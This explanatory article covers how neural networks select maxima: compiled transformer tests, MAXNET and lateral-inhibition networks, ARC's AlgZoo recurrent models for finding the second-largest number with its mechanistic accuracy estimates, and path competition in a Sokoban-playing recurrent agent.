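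The main objection to these tests is that compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained weights are dense and often store several variables in the same dimensions. A method could pass the test by relying on this sparsity and separation, then fail on a trained model. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement, not a full validation. They add that some methods might depend on features that only trained models have, so failing the test isn't conclusive either.

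Rotating the residual stream would make the test harder, because it spreads each variable over many dimensions and someone reading individual activations would no longer see the counts. But the rotation cancels out when the weight matrices are multiplied together, so an investigator who computed the full QK table, as Gross and colleagues did for Max-of-K, would still find the same pattern of zeros and ones.

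Lindner and colleagues also compressed their compiled networks by gradient descent. They trained one matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left all the other weights unchanged. The objective was to match the original network's output and its activations in every layer. A program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens that are an "x" needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to work as well as before. The compressed network dropped the entries for irrelevant tokens and stored some of the others in overlapping directions, as trained networks often do.

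The sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but the average cosine similarity between its activations and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each item's target position. The original stores this variable as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network appears to store it as a single number, even though gradient descent was rewarded for copying the original exactly. The target position is the number of smaller items, so it corresponds to the count that decides the winner in the maximum program. Compression makes a compiled network more realistic, but the original program may no longer accurately describe how the network works.

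## Hand-designed recurrent networks with mutual inhibition

The compiled maximum program compares numbers in one attention layer and selects the winner in another. A recurrent network can do both by applying one rule repeatedly. Each alternative has a unit whose activity starts at that alternative's score, and the units inhibit one another until only one remains active. Researchers designed such networks by hand decades before transformers, so the mathematics is well understood. A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban has similar inhibition between two paths.

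The idea of lateral inhibition came from biology. *Recurrent neural networks* (Grossberg, 2013) describes Hartline and Ratliff's 1957 model of the horseshoe crab's eye, in which each cell's response is its own excitation minus a weighted sum of the amounts by which other cells' responses exceed a threshold.

### The MAXNET rule

MAXNET is one of the simplest networks of this kind. Lippmann (1987), in *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets*, used it as the last stage of a pattern classifier. An earlier stage computes how well the input matches each class, and these scores become the starting activities of the MAXNET units. The input then disappears, and all the units update together at every step:

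new activity = ReLU(own activity − ε × sum of the rivals' activities)

The inhibition strength, ε, is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Nothing in MAXNET is trained.

Suppose three units start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.3. In the first step, the first unit drops to 0.6 − 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.36. The third would drop to 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.1 = −0.03, which the ReLU turns into 0.

| Step | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Lead of first over second |
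|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0 | 0 | 0.244 |

After four steps only the first unit is active. It has no active rivals left, so it stays at 0.244.

The first unit's lead over the second grows by a factor of 1.3 at each step until the second unit reaches zero. Any other active units inhibit both equally, so their effect cancels out in the difference between the two activities, a and b:

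(a − εb) − (b − εa) = (1 + ε)(a − b)

When only these two units are active, their sum also shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε, here 0.7, at each step. The weaker unit reaches zero once the lead is as large as the sum. This takes longer when the lead starts small, as the following two-unit runs show. The stronger unit starts at 0.6 in all of them.

| Rival's starting activity | Steps until one unit is active | Winner's final activity |
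|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 0.59 | 8 | 0.075 |
| 0.599 | 12 | 0.020 |
| 0.5999 | 16 | 0.005 |

Making the gap ten times smaller adds about four steps. A network that has to answer after a fixed number of steps may therefore still have two active units when the gap is small.

The number of steps depends on the size of the gap relative to the activities. Starting at 6 and 5 instead of 0.6 and 0.5 still takes four steps, but starting at 10.6 and 10.5 takes nine. A softmax, by contrast, depends only on the absolute differences between scores.

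The last column shows that MAXNET finds the argmax but loses the winner's original value. Its final activity mostly reflects how close the contest was. If the max is also needed, the network has to keep a copy of the scores. *Discrimination Networks for Maximum Selection* proposes a different competitive network that signals how strong the evidence for the winner is.

### How strong the inhibition must be

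The inhibition must not reduce the leader's activity to zero. In a network of M units, the rivals' activities add up to less than M − 1 times the leader's, unless all the units are tied. The leader's activity therefore stays positive if ε is at most 1/(M − 1). *Fixed Weight Competitive Nets* (Leung, 2007) recommends this value for speed, although textbooks give a stricter limit of 1/M. Any smaller positive ε also works if there is a single leader, because the leader's advantage over each active rival grows by a constant factor at each step while no activity rises, so every rival eventually reaches zero.

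Stronger inhibition can select the winner in fewer steps, but on some inputs it sets every unit to zero. For 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, an ε of 0.6 leaves only the first unit active after one step, while an ε of 0.75 or more sets all three to zero. For 0.6, 0.59 and 0.58, even an ε of 0.6 sets all three to zero. The designer can't set ε to the best value for each input, because that value depends on which unit is largest.

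MAXNET still produces a winner when inhibition is very weak, but it does so slowly. With an ε of 0.01, two units that start at 0.6 and 0.5 need 120 steps instead of 4. Large networks are unavoidably slow because the safe limit on ε shrinks as units are added. If ε is about 1/m in a network of m units, the difference between two active units grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/m per step, so it takes roughly m·ln(n) steps to become n times larger.

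Formal results agree with this estimate. *Single-iteration Threshold Hamming Networks* reports that, for m random patterns of n bits each, the selection stage of Lippmann's classifier needs a number of steps proportional to m·ln(mn), or on the order of 1,000 steps for 100 patterns of 1,000 bits. This result comes from Floréen (1991), who proved a tight bound on convergence time in *The convergence of Hamming memory networks* and found that convergence is slowest when several patterns match the input equally well. Koutroumbas and Kalouptsidis (1994), in *Qualitative analysis of the parallel and asynchronous modes of the Hamming network*, gave conditions under which the network converges in a finite number of steps, including when the units don't all update together.

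MAXNET cannot break an exact tie. If the units start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 and ε is 0.3, the first step takes the third unit to 0 and the other two to 0.26. Those two then shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step, and both approach zero. *A new Maxnet* (2004) describes a version that finds all tied maxima and uses changing inhibitory weights to converge faster.

Noise can break a tie, but the winner is then arbitrary. A difference of one millionth between two units near 0.5 produces a winner after 23 steps. Noise is more likely to change the winner early on, because the lead is still small. In the three-unit example, adding 0.15 to the second unit at the start would make it win, but adding the same amount after the third step would not.

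### One shared inhibitory unit

In MAXNET, every unit inhibits every other unit directly, so a thousand units need 999,000 inhibitory connections. A shared inhibitory unit can replace them. If S is the sum of all the activities, including the unit's own, the quantity inside the ReLU is

own activity − ε × (S − own activity) = (1 + ε) × own activity − ε × S

One unit can compute S and send the same inhibition to every competitor, while each competitor excites itself with a weight of 1 + ε. A thousand competitors then need only 3,000 connections, because each has one to the shared unit, one from it and one to itself.

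Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, describe a shared version of a more general network that finds the K largest scores. A constant input, the same for every unit, sets the number of winners. They prove that the units never change their rank order, that equal units stay equal, and that the K units with the largest starting values win if the units respond steeply enough. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, describes an electronic circuit by Lazzaro and colleagues that shares inhibition by adding currents on a single wire. The circuit approximates winner-take-all among n inputs with only 2n transistors.

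The direct and shared versions of MAXNET give identical activities if the shared unit responds instantly, but their weights differ. The shared version has no negative weight from one competitor to another. Its inhibition subtracts the same amount from every competitor, so it can't increase the leader's advantage by itself. The advantage grows because each competitor excites itself.

Self-excitation has a clearer role in networks whose units leak (lose activity over time) and receive sustained input. *Computation in Dynamically Bounded Asymmetric Systems* analyses such a network, with ReLU units and one shared inhibitory unit. Suppose the leak removes activity at a rate of 1 and each competitor excites itself with weight α. If α is 0.5, two competitors can both stay active and settle with a difference in activity twice the difference between their inputs. If α is greater than 1, the difference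 in activity keeps growing until one of them drops out. The shared inhibition must then be strong enough to keep the winner's activity from growing without limit.

For units with a curved response, the strength of self-excitation also depends on the slope of the curve. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making Can Be Reduced to a One-Dimensional Nonlinear Diffusion Equation* finds that two noisy groups of neurons with shared inhibition begin winner-take-all behaviour when the self-excitation multiplied by the slope reaches 1.

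### Keeping the choice after the input has gone

Once a unit wins in MAXNET, it stays active without input because its weight on its own previous activity is exactly 1. With a weight of 0.99, its activity would fall to 37% of its starting level after 100 steps, and with 1.01 it would grow 2.7-fold in that time and keep growing. *A Neurodynamic Model of Feature-Based Spatial Selection* notes that competitive networks of linear-threshold units, which respond like ReLUs, need finely tuned connections to be stable.

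A weight above 1 works if the activity has a ceiling, since the winner then rises to the ceiling and stays there. But the network also amplifies noise. With a weight of 1.1 and a ceiling of 1, a stray activity of 0.001 in an otherwise silent network reaches the ceiling in 73 steps.

Grossberg (1973), in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks*, analysed a network that can avoid both problems. After the input has gone, the activity xᵢ of each unit changes at the rate

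−A·xᵢ + (B − xᵢ)·f(xᵢ) − xᵢ·(sum of f(x) over the rivals)

Here A is the rate of decay, B is the ceiling and f is the signal that a unit sends to itself and its rivals. Dividing by xᵢ gives the growth rate relative to the unit's current activity:

B·f(xᵢ)/xᵢ − A − (sum of f(x) over all units)

The last two terms are the same for every unit, so the result of the competition depends on f(x)/x. If f(x) is proportional to x, all the units grow or shrink by the same factor. The network then keeps the original pattern, but amplifies noise as much as real inputs. If f rises more slowly than x, the weaker units catch up until all the active units are equal. If f rises faster, as x² does, the most active unit grows relative to the others until it is the only one still active.

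Suppose f(x) = x², A = 2 and B = 3. Once a single unit remains, its activity changes at the rate −x(x − 1)(x − 2), so it fades to 0 if it starts below 1 and settles at 2 if it starts above 1. Weak noise dies out, and a strong enough choice persists without finely tuned weights. The winner's original value is lost here too, because every surviving winner ends at 2.

Grossberg also showed that an S-shaped f, which rises quickly at low activities and levels off at high ones, can preserve several alternatives. Activities that start below a threshold disappear, while those above it survive and become more distinct. Mutual inhibition alone therefore doesn't guarantee a single winner.

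### Random competition between spiking units

Some networks use spiking units, which at each step either fire or stay silent. If the inputs work the same way, all the firing inputs are tied, and the network has to pick any one of them. *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that does this with random firing and two shared inhibitory units. One inhibitor usually fires when at least one output fires, and the other when at least two do.

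While both inhibitors fire, each active output has about a one-half chance of dropping out at each step. If 1,024 outputs are active, about 512 remain after one step and 256 after two, so roughly ten steps are enough to leave one or a few. When exactly one output remains, the second inhibitor stops. The winner's self-excitation balances the remaining inhibition, which still keeps the others silent. If all the outputs drop out at once, the competition starts again. *A Basic Compositional Model for Spiking Neural Networks* (2018) states that the time needed to settle with a failure probability of at most δ grows no faster than log(n)·log(1/δ), where n is the number of outputs.

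*Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (2016) argues that a single inhibitor can't both turn off the competing outputs and keep the winner active. With about log(n) inhibitors for n outputs, the expected settling time doesn't grow with n. If k outputs are active and each stays active after a step with probability 1/k, exactly one remains about 37% of the time, even when k is large. Randomness therefore breaks the ties that stop MAXNET, but these networks don't find the largest of several different scores.

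### The computational power of winner-take-all

Maass studied how much a winner-take-all operation adds to an ordinary feedforward network by comparing the operation with threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. A feedforward circuit of threshold gates needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates to compute the argmax of n different real numbers, which is 500,500 gates for a thousand numbers. The obvious design, with one gate for each pair of numbers and one for each output, uses exactly this minimum.

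The proof considers the case where one number overtakes another while all the rest are lower. Some gate must switch exactly when the two are equal. If that gate also read a third number directly, a small change in the third number would shift the switching point. Every pair therefore needs a gate that reads those two numbers and no others. A ReLU tournament can find the max with far fewer units because each unit can output a numerical value, while a threshold gate outputs only 0 or 1.

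The result also limits recurrent circuits of threshold gates. A recurrent circuit of s gates run for t steps is equivalent to a feedforward circuit of s·t gates, so a thousand gates would need at least 501 steps to find the argmax of a thousand numbers. This limit doesn't apply to MAXNET, whose units have graded activities.

Maass also proved that a single gate marking its k largest inputs can replace any two-layer threshold circuit with one output, except on a negligible set of inputs. The gate's inputs are weighted sums with only positive weights. For example, testing whether a − 2b is greater than 3 normally requires a negative weight on b, but a competition between a and 2b + 3 gives the same answer. A soft version of the gate, whose outputs vary continuously, can approximate any continuous function. Finding a winner-take-all stage therefore doesn't show that its units represent the options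 in a task, since the competition could be part of some other calculation.

### Traces of competition in the activities

Mutual inhibition also leaves signs that an investigator can see without reading the weights. They are clearest when the input continues during the competition. Suppose two units start at 0 and update by the rule

new activity = own activity + own input − 0.3 × rival's activity

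with each result kept between 0 and 1. The first unit receives an input of 0.1 at every step and the second receives 0.05.

| Step | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Both alternatives are active at first, and then the second one falls even though its input hasn't changed. If each unit only added up its own inputs, both would keep rising. The fall is better evidence of inhibition than the early period when both are active. As in MAXNET, that period lasts longer when the two inputs are closer in strength.

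The choice can also persist when the inputs reverse. If the first unit's input drops to 0.05 and the second's rises to 0.1 after step 3, the first unit still wins, but if this happens after step 2, the second unit wins. At each step, the reversed inputs reduce the first unit's lead by 0.05, while inhibition increases it by 0.3 times its current size. The first unit therefore wins if its lead is greater than about 0.167 when the inputs reverse. The lead is 0.115 after step 2 and about 0.2 after step 3.

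By step 11, the second unit needs an input of more than 0.3 just to become active again, although an advantage of 0.05 was enough to determine the original winner. If both inputs disappear, the first unit stays at 1. The same inputs can therefore lead to different choices, depending on which unit was ahead when they arrived.

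## Small recurrent networks trained to find the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers. Unlike MAXNET, these models get their weights from training. Each has between 8 and 1,408 weights and performs a simple algorithmic task. The family that ARC has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second largest. In one of these models, two neurons together hold the running maximum, the largest input so far.

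### The task and the models

Each model has one layer of ReLU units, which ARC calls neurons. Its state h starts at zero and changes with each input x:

new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

After the last input, a final matrix V turns the state into one logit per position:

logits = V·h

The networks have no constant terms, and the matrices W, u and V hold all the weights. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so about half of them are negative.

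| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

As in Max-of-K, a line of ordinary code picks the largest logit, but with three or more numbers the network must do some of the comparing itself. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3, the second largest is 2, so the logit for the second position must be higher than the logit for the third. If the first input changes from 1 to 4, the second largest becomes 3, and the order of those two logits must reverse. The 2 and the 3 haven't changed, so at least one of their logits must depend on other numbers in the list, and a network that scored each number separately would fail.

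### Two neurons for two numbers

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, and the trained model finds it by comparing them. Giving each position a logit equal to minus its number would also identify the smaller one, but the network would have to store both numbers, which two ReLU neurons can't do when each number may be positive or negative.

The hand-built version is the easiest to follow. Call the neurons A and B:

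new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(A − B − x)

Each neuron excites the other and inhibits itself, the reverse of MAXNET. After the network reads the first number, x₀, neuron A is ReLU(x₀) and neuron B is ReLU(−x₀), so A − B equals x₀. After it reads the second number, x₁, A becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B becomes ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The logit for the first position is A − B, and the logit for the second is B − A.

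For the inputs 3 and 2, the state is (3, 0) after the first number and (0, 1) after the second. The logits are −1 and 1, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 2. For −1 and 2, the states are (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the network picks the first position.

ARC found the same pattern of signs in the trained model, after rescaling the neurons in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. The sizes of the weights are different. Each neuron's weight on itself is between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron is 1 or more. If the first number is positive, the state after the second number is

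A = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀)

B = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. When x₁ is far above x₀, only A is active, and when x₁ is far below, only B is. Close to a tie both are active, and the second logit minus the first is

β·B − α·A = (αp + βr)·x₀ − (α + β)·x₁

where α and β are positive numbers that come from the output weights. This difference changes sign exactly at x₀ = x₁ only if αp + βr equals α + β.

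For example, with α = β = 1, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2, the inputs 1 and 1.1 give A = 0.3 and B = 0.1. B − A is then −0.2, so the network correctly picks the first position. Neither neuron measures the difference between the inputs correctly, but their errors cancel in the subtraction.

When the first number is negative, the other two recurrent weights must satisfy a second condition of the same kind. In the trained model, both conditions hold to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore gives a wrong answer only when the ratio of the two inputs is within about 1 part in 2,048 of 1, and only on one side of the tie.

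This is enough to calculate the error rate. If we plot x₀ against x₁, the wrong answers lie in two thin wedges between the line x₀ = x₁ and the network's actual boundary. Each wedge spans about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they span about 1/2,048. All directions are equally likely under the normal distribution, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle's 2π radians. That is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the model.

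### A running maximum in two neurons

The 432-weight model has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. After rescaling, ARC found that two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. To a good approximation, they follow these rules:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Let M be the sum of neurons 2 and 4 before the new input x arrives. Neuron 2 then becomes M, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M. Their new sum is M + ReLU(x − M), which equals the larger of M and x. ReLU networks use the same identity to compute a maximum. The sum starts at 0 and is updated this way at every step, so it is always the largest input so far, or 0 if no input has been positive.

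| Input | Neuron 2 (older maximum) | Neuron 4 (excess of the new input) | Sum (running maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

When 1.2 arrives, neuron 2 takes over the old maximum of 0.5, and neuron 4 holds the difference of 0.7. At the next step, neuron 2 adds that difference and reaches 1.2. The 0.3 is too small to activate neuron 4.

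Unlike MAXNET, these two neurons preserve the winner's original value, because neuron 2 feeds its activity back to itself with a weight of about 1. Even with a weight of 0.99, a maximum at the start of a list of ten numbers would shrink to about 91% of its value by the end.

### Maxima with one number left out

The running maximum doesn't reveal which number is in second place. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 add some of the missing information:

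new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

Neuron 7 does the reverse of neuron 4, holding the amount by which the new input falls short of the running maximum. Together, the two neurons compare each new number with the running maximum, just as A and B compare the two numbers in the smallest model.

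Neuron 6 uses neuron 2 without neuron 4. Neuron 2 alone holds the maximum from before the previous input, so neuron 6 compares the new input with the largest earlier number other than the previous one. ARC calls that value a leave-one-out maximum.

Neuron 1 compares the new input with a leave-one-out maximum, which excludes the input from two steps back. The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the running maximum. Neurons 6 and 7 both subtracted the same input at the previous step, so that input cancels when neuron 1 takes the difference between them. This difference is the (negative) change in the maximum when one number is left out, and adding it to the running maximum gives the leave-one-out maximum.

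A fourth number, 0.7, shows all of this at work:

| Input | Neuron 7 (compares with all earlier inputs) | Neuron 6 (omits the previous input) | Neuron 1 (omits the input two steps back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

After the last input, neuron 7 is active, so 0.7 isn't the largest number. Neuron 1 is at zero, so 1.2 is the only number larger than 0.7, which makes 0.7 the second largest. The 0.3 isn't the second largest, because neuron 6 is still active when the 1.2 is left out.

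The test works only if some neuron leaves out the number that is currently the largest. That number could be in any position, so a network needs a leave-one-out maximum for each one. ARC's hand-built network reaches 99% accuracy by using its 22 neurons to compute all ten of these maxima. The trained network has 16 neurons, and ARC identified such features in only a few of them.

The network also has to keep some record of when the second-largest number arrived, because the final leave-one-out maxima are not enough to locate it. Leaving out each number in turn from the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 gives maxima of 1.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The list 0.3, 1.2, 0.5 gives the same three values, although its second-largest number is in a different position.

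### The other eleven neurons

ARC lists three gaps in its account of the 432-weight model. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, so they don't separate into small circuits. Most of the trained neurons also have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. Finally, the rules above are approximations, and ARC hasn't worked out how their errors build up, which matters more for the more complex neurons.

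In the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*, readers took the analysis further. One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the recurrent part of their input, before the new number is added, is close to

a·M + b·max(S, 0)

where M is the running maximum and S is the second-largest number so far. The coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how many steps ago the maximum arrived. The formula fits very well overall (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), though less well on some subsets of inputs, at about 0.95. It also fits the leave-one-out account. A leave-one-out maximum equals S if the omitted number is the largest so far and M otherwise, so its coefficients should change with the age of the maximum. But the reader did not know how the model keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

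A second reader proposed an explanation. The state appears to follow a spiral over time, so its angle records how long ago a number arrived. The output matrix converts this angle into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, shifts the output from the position of the largest number to that of the second largest. The sign of this pattern depends on which of the two numbers came first.

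The order of the two numbers also affects which neurons are active. If the largest number comes first, which comparing neurons are at zero depends on how many steps separate the two numbers. If the second largest comes first, all of those neurons go to zero when the largest arrives. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear, so the remaining steps can be combined into a single matrix.

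This reader also found that setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100%. So its errors on ordinary lists must come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. The reader's formula for the final state includes only the two largest numbers, so it helps explain how the network finds the second-largest but not why it fails on 4.7% of lists.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

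ARC judges an explanation by whether it leads to a good estimate of the model's accuracy. The estimate has to be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the structure of the network and does not generalise from examples. The wedge calculation for the smallest model and a guess of 10% for a model that chooses among ten positions are both mechanistic estimates, although the guess is very poor.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the network probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can count those hundred cases, but can't assume anything about the other inputs unless they have found a reason in the network's structure.

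A mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy matches random sampling if it is at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. If we run a model on N random lists, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is v/N, where v is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. For an accuracy of 95.3%, v is about 0.045, so 10,000 lists give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. One run of the 432-weight model takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million.

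ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists if it can use a short explanation of the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could just contain the right answer, the formal version of the principle requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. For the 432-weight model, ARC proposes adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies so that a method gains little from happening to be right about one network.

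ARC's estimates only have to be close on average, whereas the proofs for Max-of-K had to guarantee a lower bound. ARC also doesn't require the explanation to make sense to people. It could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, provided an algorithm can use it.

ARC has a second, stricter test, called surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of luck an explanation relies on. Checking a sign that could have gone either way costs 1 bit, and checking that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 costs 11. The explanation of the smallest model costs about 40 bits:

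- 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones
- 4 for checking which input has the larger coefficient in the four regions away from a tie
- 22 for the two conditions that make the errors cancel near a tie

ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. ARC thinks the smallest model plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make those two conditions hold.

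The smallest model is easy to check because its output consists of only six linear pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A model with 16 neurons and ten steps has 160 places where a ReLU can be on or off, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Checking them one by one would take far longer than sampling and require more bits than the weights contain.

For the 32-weight model, ARC used approximate symmetries among the neurons to avoid checking every piece separately, and produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this model, though it is less confident than it is about the smallest one. It has no estimate for the 432-weight model that competes with sampling, and says that finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

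### Progress later in 2026

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked the second reader to turn the spiral account into an estimate of accuracy. That would mean deriving the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of measuring them by running the model, as the reader had done. In a later comment, Hilton called the readers' progress fairly marginal and said the challenge was still not much closer to a solution. He could recall no other work on these models in the previous six months. The readers analysed only the 432-weight recurrent network, so the AlgZoo transformers still lack a comparable analysis.

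ARC made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward networks with random weights. Their method starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, correcting for departures from a normal distribution, without running any inputs through the network. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

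The AlgZoo models are harder for this method, even though they are much smaller. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with corrections up to order K, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. In the networks they studied, L/n is 4/256, or about 0.016, so each further correction greatly reduces this bound. If each of the ten steps of the 432-weight model counts as a layer, its ratio is 10/16, or about 0.63, and further corrections would reduce the bound much less. Training also gave this model's weights the precise relationships that produce the running maximum, so they are not random.

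ARC acknowledges that estimates for trained networks are difficult even for tiny models. It plans to find good methods for random networks and then adapt them to each step of training. In 2026 it ran a public contest to improve the methods for random networks, particularly deeper ones. The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units. It closed on October 17, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

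### A subtraction in the trained weights

The finding that the 432-weight model compares its inputs holds even though the analysis fails ARC's standard. One neuron is enough to show that the model learned to compare, whereas predicting its accuracy would require knowing how all 16 neurons interact on every kind of list.

Neuron 4 has a weight of about +1 on the new input and about −1 on each of the two neurons that hold the running maximum. If the first input in the example rises from 0.5 to 1 and the second stays at 1.2, neuron 4's activation after the second input falls from 0.7 to 0.2. In Max-of-K, the softmax does the comparison, but the recurrent network has no softmax between its inputs and its logits, so its weights have to do the comparison by subtraction.

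This comparison would have been hard to find by ablation. The second reader reported that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the drop in accuracy would not have singled out neurons 2 and 4. They stood out because they receive so little input from the rest of the network. If training had spread the running maximum over all 16 neurons, the network could have made the same comparison without any single neuron that represents it.

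Finding the second-largest of three or more numbers requires the logits to depend on more than one input, so training had to produce some form of comparison. The AlgZoo models show that gradient descent can produce a subtraction between inputs when the task requires a comparison. They don't show that it would do so for finding the largest number, where scoring each input separately is enough.

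## A Sokoban-playing recurrent network that chooses between two paths

A recurrent network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned weights that make rival directions inhibit each other, much as the units of MAXNET do. When a box can reach its target by two paths, both appear in the network's activations, and one soon disappears. Unlike finding the second-largest number, playing Sokoban doesn't obviously require a learned comparison, because a network could score each possible move separately.

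### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used to train this network have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid, with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced this type of agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in component for simulating future positions. It learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released the version described here in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It has about 1.29 million weights and was trained for two billion steps. It received a reward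 of 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network's state has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the level. To update a square, a layer reads the 3 × 3 block of squares around it and a summary of the whole grid, using the same weights at every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

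The agent solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3% if it first sees the starting position for six extra steps without being able to move. Guez and colleagues had taken this kind of improvement as a sign of planning, but it doesn't show what the network does with the extra time.

### Channels that mark future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 channels and found that many mark future moves in a particular direction. For example, if a box-down channel is active at a square, the agent will probably push a box down from that square later. A series of active squares, each leading to the next, forms a path. The conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), is named after these path channels.

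Of the 59 path channels, 20 mark box movements, 10 mark the agent's own movements and 29 combine several directions. They are hard to recognize at first because some mark a move with a negative number and many are shifted by a square or two from the real level. Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct for both.

The path channels also carry most of the network's memory of its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones computed from a single observation, which removes anything built up over earlier steps, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

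Some path channels are short-term and mainly predict the next 10 moves, while others are long-term and predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The distinction matters when two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second later going down. A short-term channel then holds the move to the right, and a long-term channel holds the move down. Only short-term channels compete with each other, so the first box's plan doesn't erase the second's.

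### How paths grow and shrink

The layers that process the level's image start short path segments at the boxes and targets. The recurrent weights then extend these segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. One group of weights continues a segment in a straight line, and a weaker group makes it turn. Walls and targets add negative activity, which stops the segments from extending further.

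Negative activity also removes dead ends. The weights that extend a path carry both positive and negative activity along it, so a path that hits a wall can lose its activity square by square, back to the last junction.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a constructed 20 × 20 level. At one junction, the straight continuation was far more active than the turn and won, but it led to a wall. Negative activity then travelled back to the junction and weakened the winner, and the path grew along the other branch. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. This network can therefore reverse a selection, unlike MAXNET, where a unit that has reached zero never recovers.

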